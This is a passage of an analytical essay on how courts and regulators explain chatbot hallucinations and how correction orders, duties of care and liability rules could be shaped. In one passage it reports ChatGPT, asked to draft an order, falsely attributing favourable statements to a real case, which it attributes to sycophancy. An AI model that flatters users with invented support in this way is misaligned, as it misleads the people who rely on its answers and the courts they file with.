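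Fine-tuning, which noyb asked for, also has drawbacks. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts can interfere with similar old ones. And "unlearning", meaning further training to make a model forget something, can be largely reversed. According to *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), models trained to forget while staying useful retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Rounding the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning seems to change each weight only slightly, so a weight of 0.52 might become 0.54, and rounding turns both into 0.5.

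A filter checks a model's output without changing the model. OpenAI described a crude filter that blocks everything about a person. A second model could instead check only for claims that Berg committed a crime. This is much easier than checking whether statements in general are true, because the company knows which claim is false.

Retrieval seems to have worked for Holmen. The false story stopped once ChatGPT began searching the web, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. For someone with no web pages, a search may find only people with the same name, and the Munich ruling on AI Overviews shows what can result. The company could keep its own list of corrections and add Berg's to the prompt whenever his name appears, but that list would also store personal data, indexed by name.

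The methods would probably fail in different places:

| Situation | Edited weights | Filter for this claim | Correction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks who Jonas Berg is | Works if the edit carries over to this wording | Works if the filter recognises the claim | Usually works, though learned associations can override it |
| A user asks which plumbers in Bergen have committed fraud | May fail, because the edit acts on his name in the prompt | Works | Fails, because his name is not in the prompt |
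| A user asks about a footballer called Jonas Berg | May damage true facts about the footballer | Little effect, unless he has a conviction | May confuse the two men |
| Someone runs a downloaded copy of the model | The edit stays in place | No protection | No protection |

For a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers, combining a filter with a correction in the prompt looks better than editing the model's weights. If the company publishes the weights, editing them is the only one of these methods that affects every copy, but it is also the least reliable.

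### What an order to correct a model could require

The EDPB's description fits the evidence best. Some models hold long texts and many facts about well-known people that simple questions can bring out, but they may hold nothing about a private person, or only a home town. Only testing a particular model can show what it holds. The Munich judges applied much the same test to lyrics and wisely left open how the model stores them. The Hamburg authority is right that a model has no file on Mia Müller that a developer can open and correct, but wrong to conclude from this that the model contains no information about anyone.

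The board lists measures that an authority could impose after finding unlawful processing, from a fine to erasing part of the training data or, if lesser measures are not enough, the model itself. The authority has to consider whether a measure is proportionate and technically feasible. Erasing a model because it generated a false story about Holmen would be hard to justify, and a new model trained without any data about him could generate another false claim that he committed a crime.

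An order to delete a fact from the weights would be difficult to enforce. The authority would need access to the model, and it would have to check that the fact did not return after rounding, further training or a change of wording. An order about results is easier to check. It could require that the chatbot no longer accuse Holmen of a crime, in any common wording or language, with web search on or off. If the true rate of false accusations is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is

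(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So 300 clean answers would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, at least for the kinds of question in the test. For an accusation of murder, an authority might want a much lower rate, and 3,000 clean answers would be equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

Such an order is also possible on Hamburg's view, because it concerns the output. It could also resolve the birthday complaint without anyone finding the date in the weights. In that complaint, noyb objected that ChatGPT gave a wrong date "instead of telling users that it doesn't have the necessary data". Having ChatGPT decline that one question would be a much narrower remedy than blocking everything about the man.

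## How the explanations shape rules, duties of care and forecasts

The Hamburg authority's view that people cannot demand the correction of a model depends on its claim that models contain no personal data, while an order about a chatbot's output works either way. The other official texts also differ in how much rests on the explanation:

| Official text | Mechanism given | How it fares | Does the result depend on it? |
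|---|---|---|---|
| *Seither*, Michigan | Chatbots guess words and cannot tell whether a sentence is true | Too broad, since probes can read some information about truth | No. Lawyers must read the cases they cite |
| *Jarrus*, Michigan | Models cannot monitor their own thinking | Wrong in general, though the signal is poor for familiar names | No. Litigants must make a reasonable inquiry |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, England and Wales | Mainly missing or biased training data | Partly right, but models also fail to recall facts they have stored | No. Judges must check every output |
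| Supreme Court guide, Singapore | Chatbots predict words and cannot tell if an answer is accurate | Too broad | No. Users must check a reliable source |
| *Walters*, Georgia | Some errors remain whatever a developer does | True, but developers can prevent many errors | No, because Walters named no missing precaution. A later case could turn on it |
| AI Overviews ruling, Munich | The system writes new statements of its own | Right | Partly. The judges also asked how readers understand an overview |
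| University campus ruling, Hangzhou | A provider cannot foresee or check every answer | Right about guaranteeing accuracy, doubtful about rating risk | Yes, for the limits of the provider's duty |
| Attorneys general, US | Training on ratings rewards agreement | Well supported, but nobody knows how many errors it causes | For some of the changes they want |
| White House, US | Training for an ideology makes models less accurate | Possible, but the orders cite no test | Yes, for the claim that state laws may force false results |
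| Data protection authority, Hamburg | Models contain no personal data | Wrong, at least for well-known people | Yes |
| European Data Protection Board | Training data may remain in the weights | Right for some models and some people | Yes, but authorities must test each model |
| Song lyrics ruling, Munich | The model contains the lyrics | Well supported for whole songs | Yes |

The least tested explanations are mostly ones that the outcome did not depend on. In a dispute about fake citations, neither side gains by arguing over what a model represents internally, so nobody corrects the judge. In the lyrics case, the outcome depended on what the model contained, and both sides presented demonstrations. But an explanation that affects the outcome does not always get this scrutiny. Of the court cases in the table, only *Walters* seems to have had an expert witness on why models err, and he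 testified for OpenAI and nobody rebutted him.

### A duty to check needs only an error rate

In a Princeton test, GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. If r is the share of invented citations and a brief has n of them, the chance that it contains at least one invented citation is

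1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

as long as the errors are independent. With ten citations at this rate, the chance is 49%. Suppose a much better chatbot invents only one citation in 1,000. A lawyer who files 50 such briefs a year without checking still has a 39% chance of citing an invented case. The lawyer should still look up every case, whatever causes the errors.

Judges have reasoned similarly. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v. LeTennier* (2026), a dispute over a foreclosed home before the New York Appellate Division, Third Department, a lawyer cited at least 23 invented cases. He estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court called this "simply unacceptable" even if true, and fined him $5,000 for the invented citations.

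*Lnu v. Blanche*, a June 2026 order from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned two immigration lawyers who had let unlicensed staff write their briefs. No licensed lawyer had read the cases. The judges wrote that the rules "do not turn on the source of such error". A lawyer breaks them by signing and filing a brief with a false citation, whether the citation came from software or from "his own natural intelligence". The source mattered only to the duty of candour, because the lawyers had denied that anyone used AI. The court suspended both lawyers, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

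The Ninth Circuit described the kinds of mistakes language models make, not how the models work, and cited the 17% and 33% error rates that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools. Those figures date from 2024, as the judges noted, but they are enough to show that lawyers have to check the tools' output.

A duty that applies whatever the cause of an error also needs no special rule for AI. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, once proposed such a rule and asked for comments. Many of the 13 replies argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court dropped the proposal. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the Sixth Circuit's April 2026 statement that the duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

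### How an explanation spreads

Judge Behm called chatbots "word guessers" on 28 July 2025, and the legal news service Mealey's used the phrase in a headline eight days later. On 1 December, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan quoted most of Behm's passage in *Lothamer Tax Resolution, Inc. v. Kimmel* (2025), introducing it with "As one court has explained".

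Jarbou left out the footnotes, as judges commonly do when they quote. Those footnotes named the only source Behm gave for her account, Mark Riedl's online primer, so readers of the passage in *Lothamer* see a court's explanation with no sign of where the court got it.

Paul Kimmel, who represented himself, blamed his false citations on editing mistakes and unreliable web pages. Jarbou thought he had probably used AI but did not need to decide whether he had. She fined him $2,900, or $100 for each of 29 false citations, and remarked that inventing them himself would have been worse. Her ruling explains at length how chatbots work, but it would stand even if Kimmel had never used one.

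The training-data explanation has spread further. LawDroid Manifesto's *Hallucinations* (2024) shows that the first sentence of the definition shared by Google Cloud and the English judges was circulating by August 2024, more than a year before the judges' text of October 2025. Counsel's *Fake cases* then brought the judges' version to barristers.

In New York, the appeals court judges in *LeTennier* quoted a list of causes from Google's page for customers. Five months later, the state bar association (NYSBA) published *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), which says the court "observed" these causes and does not mention Google. In April, the association had published Rovini's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (2026), which gives another list: gaps or errors in training data, confusing prompts, and answers that drift away from the question.

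The *LeTennier* judges took a second explanation from a California ruling. According to that ruling, developers design models to "maximize the chance of giving an answer", so a model is more likely to answer wrongly than to abstain. This explanation is better than the first, and it resembles the finding of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. But the judges called the result "an inherent product" of the technology, even though models differ greatly in how often they abstain.

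They also used it to explain why chatbots misdescribe real cases in the user's favour. Sycophancy, or simply doing what the user asked, seems a better explanation. NYSBA describes a Kansas patent case in which someone told ChatGPT to write an order denying a particular motion, with supporting case law. ChatGPT cited a real case and falsely attributed favourable statements to it.

Legal publishers have learned to stop fake cases from spreading this way. In 2023 a New York judge attached an invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first added the full text of *Varghese*, with links to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added warnings. Three years later, only one other court had cited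 *Varghese*, to discuss the danger of fake cases.

Nobody does this for an untested account of how chatbots work. Judges quote one another because earlier rulings have authority on what the law is, but that authority doesn't extend to what happens inside a model, and a second court adds no evidence by quoting the first. American judges can accept a fact without proof only if nobody could reasonably dispute it. Researchers dispute what models represent about truth, so a party whose case depended on Behm's sentence would have good grounds to ask for evidence.

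### What a reasonable precaution is

Such evidence would matter most in a negligence case against a provider, because the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the provider should have taken. The classic American case on precautions is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible. He wrote that courts "must in the end say what is required," because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

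The Hangzhou court's standard, which is based on the industry's current measures, is more lenient and would probably have excused the tugs' owner. Under Hand's approach, a chatbot company could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors did not check citations either.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

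where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. For a precaution that prevents only some of the harm, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability. Suppose one in 10,000 answers about named people contains a false accusation, and each does $5,000 of damage on average. The expected damage is 50 cents an answer. A check that costs five cents and catches 40% of the accusations prevents 20 cents of damage, so a reasonable company would use it. A check that costs the same and catches 4% prevents only two cents.

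A court can tell these two checks apart only if it has a correct explanation of the error. For example, if an AI Overview merged information about two companies and the plaintiff blamed bad training data, the plaintiff's proposed remedy could not have prevented the error.

For invented cases, the closest thing to the tug's radio is probably an automatic search. Liu and colleagues took 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs, and inserted errors of five kinds. They then had five models look for the errors. The table shows the share that GPT-5 caught when it could search legal databases and the web:

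| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is wrong | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Overall, GPT-5 caught 82.8% when it could search, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching. It also found more than ten genuine mistakes that the briefs' authors had missed. The last figure is low because free databases often leave out official page numbers. Better access to court opinions would therefore raise it, but a better model would not help much. These figures do not show how many correct citations GPT-5 flagged, which a court would also want to know.

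Liu and colleagues want providers to build such checks into free chatbots. A plaintiff could argue that a company without them was like the tug owner. The company would reply that the plaintiff could have looked up the case. That reply would usually succeed against lawyers, but it is less convincing against a person without a lawyer, who may not know where to look.

### The European directive on defective products

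The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, takes a different approach. It will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A claimant may therefore succeed without explaining what went wrong inside the model.

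The directive would not have helped most of the people in the cases above. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not reputational damage or purely financial loss. It fits better where a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, but a company could still cite a 2021 judgment of the EU's highest court under the old directive. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like newspaper advice or a software malfunction.

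Manufacturers also have a state-of-knowledge defence, which member states can restrict. A company is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research. The relevant period also includes the time the product stays under the manufacturer's control, so research published after launch could count for a chatbot that a company runs and updates on its own servers.

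Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 that the defence for undiscoverable defects covers only dangers that nobody could have known about. A mineral water bottle had exploded and injured a child. The bottler could not have found the hairline crack in that bottle, but the industry knew that reused bottles could crack, so the defence failed. Everyone in the AI industry knows that chatbots hallucinate, so on this reasoning the defence would rarely succeed, even if nobody could discover in advance which answer would be false. It could still matter for a newly discovered kind of failure.

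### Excuses and impossible demands

Outside the directive's strict rules, a wrong explanation can make a duty of care too lax or too strict. Suppose a company that built a chatbot faces a negligence claim because it did not check the chatbot's accusations against named people. It could quote *Seither* and *Lothamer* to argue that two federal judges think a model has no way of knowing whether its sentences are true, so there was no signal to check. Behm wrote the passage to make lawyers more careful, but the company would be using it to excuse itself. The argument would also be irrelevant, because a company can compare an accusation with its sources without reading anything from the model.

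The lie detectors tested so far on language models are not nearly accurate enough for a court to find that a company had a working one and chose not to use it. A plaintiff who read only the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, might still ask for that finding. A duty to catch every lie would push companies to block a great many true statements or withdraw the product.

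The research supports requiring a company to test a specific method on a specific kind of error and act on the result. Under this requirement, the company could not claim that nothing can be done about the error, and the plaintiff would still have to show that the method works.

### Claims that models do not reason

Official texts also contain forecasts, some of them unintended. Behm wrote in *Jarrus* that a language model does not reason the way a litigant must. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells English judges that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Both statements are from the last three months of 2025, and readers will naturally take them as a guide to what the technology can do.

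On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been among the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is too hard to efficiently compute an approximation even slightly better than standard methods give. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and found that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code".

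Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof contains 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The title makes fun of "stochastic parrots", the phrase Lin gave as an example of a limited argument turning into a general account.

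The model could not have copied the Unique Games proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish a milestone of their own before the rumoured AI proof appeared. Models write their output a token at a time, so the result can still be called next-word prediction, but in that sense the phrase does not rule out any ability and is no basis for forecasting what models cannot do. The general claim that models do not reason is wrong, unless reasoning requires something beyond working out a correct argument, such as conscious thought.

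The implications for legal work are less clear. Lean rejects a faulty proof, so a model can try many times and keep what passes. No program can do the same for an argument that a court should extend an old holding. Mathematicians also state exactly what they want proved, while a litigant has to decide which facts matter and predict how the other side will respond. The Jarrus family used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription in 2025, not the systems that produced these proofs.

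Moshkovitz's other comments are just as relevant to the courts. She complained of "lots of name dropping of previous work" without reasons why it applied, and found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing". These are one expert's first impressions of one paper, and an irrelevant citation is not an invented one. Still, they suggest that a system can construct an extraordinary argument and cite its sources badly. Reasoning and citing are separate abilities, so chatbots that reason well may still invent cases, and their citations still need checking however impressive their proofs are.

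The English sentence applies only to "current" chatbots, so a reader can tell it may go out of date. Behm's sentence has no such limit, and a judge could quote it in 2030 as easily as Jarbou quoted *Seither*.

### Whether the next version will fix it

Optimists predict that invented citations are temporary. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT. They gave each model about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last. GPT-5.1's rate of invented citations was 6.57%, a statistically significant increase.

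The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose from a broader range, including less well-known ones. This may help explain the result, because a model can improve on every kind of case and still invent more citations overall. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Model | Invented, famous cases | Invented, obscure cases | Share of citations to obscure cases | Invented overall |
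|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2% | 30% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Newer | 1% | 20% | 30% | 6.7% |

Research on facts that are missing from training data or rarely mentioned in it suggests that models will make more errors about obscure cases than about well-known ones. If these gaps cause the errors, a user could lower the error rate by asking only for leading cases, but might miss the most relevant one. The explanation "They guess words" gives no reason to expect the error rate to depend on how well known a case is.

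The Princeton figures are limited as a forecast because they cover one company's free models, and GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better. The results show only that a new version can't be assumed to be more accurate than the last.

The number of court cases is not much help here either. UNC Law Library cites a database with 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026, about 60% of them involving people without a lawyer. The case count can rise even if the models are improving, because more people use chatbots or because judges have learned what to look for. It also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

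The pessimistic forecast that no version will ever fix the problem is also doubtful. GPT-5 caught every non-existent case in the Princeton test when it could search, so a product that runs such a search before answering should rarely cite one. False descriptions of real cases will probably last longer, since GPT-5 missed 16% of them even when it could search. The Ninth Circuit expects these errors to do more harm in the long run, because a reader cannot spot them without studying the case. Behm gave a similar warning in *Seither*, and it has held up better than her account of the mechanism.

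### The case for a simple explanation

A judge who calls language models "word guessers" is writing for lawyers rather than researchers. The phrase is short and easy to remember, and it gives lawyers a reason to check what a model produces. It also errs towards caution. Checking a correct citation takes a minute, while a lawyer who trusts a false one may face a fine or a suspension. Much official guidance offers far less. Liu and colleagues point out that court instructions for people without lawyers typically do not mention AI. "It guesses" is crude, but it improves on the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

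This is a good defence of the phrase as a warning to users, since a folk theory can be useful without being correct. But the defence fails when people use the phrase in a dispute about what a provider should have done. If they believe that a model has no information about truth, they expect less of the company, which harms the people its chatbot makes false claims about.

The phrase can also lead users to look for the wrong kinds of error. Models do worse at detecting their own errors about well-known subjects, and a link may not support the sentence beside it. But someone who expects guesses may check less carefully when a chatbot cites a case they recognise or links to web pages.

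Too much caution can also do harm. The *LeTennier* judges thought that AI could widen access to justice, particularly in rural areas. A person who cannot afford a lawyer and hears that chatbots only guess may give up a tool that could explain a court form or find a mistake in a citation.

A warning can be just as short without explaining why the errors happen: "A chatbot may invent cases or misdescribe real ones, and it can sound just as sure when it does, so read every case you cite." New York's court system took a similar approach in a model rule that judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. According to the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA), the rule lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to "independently ensure" that their filings contain no fabricated material.
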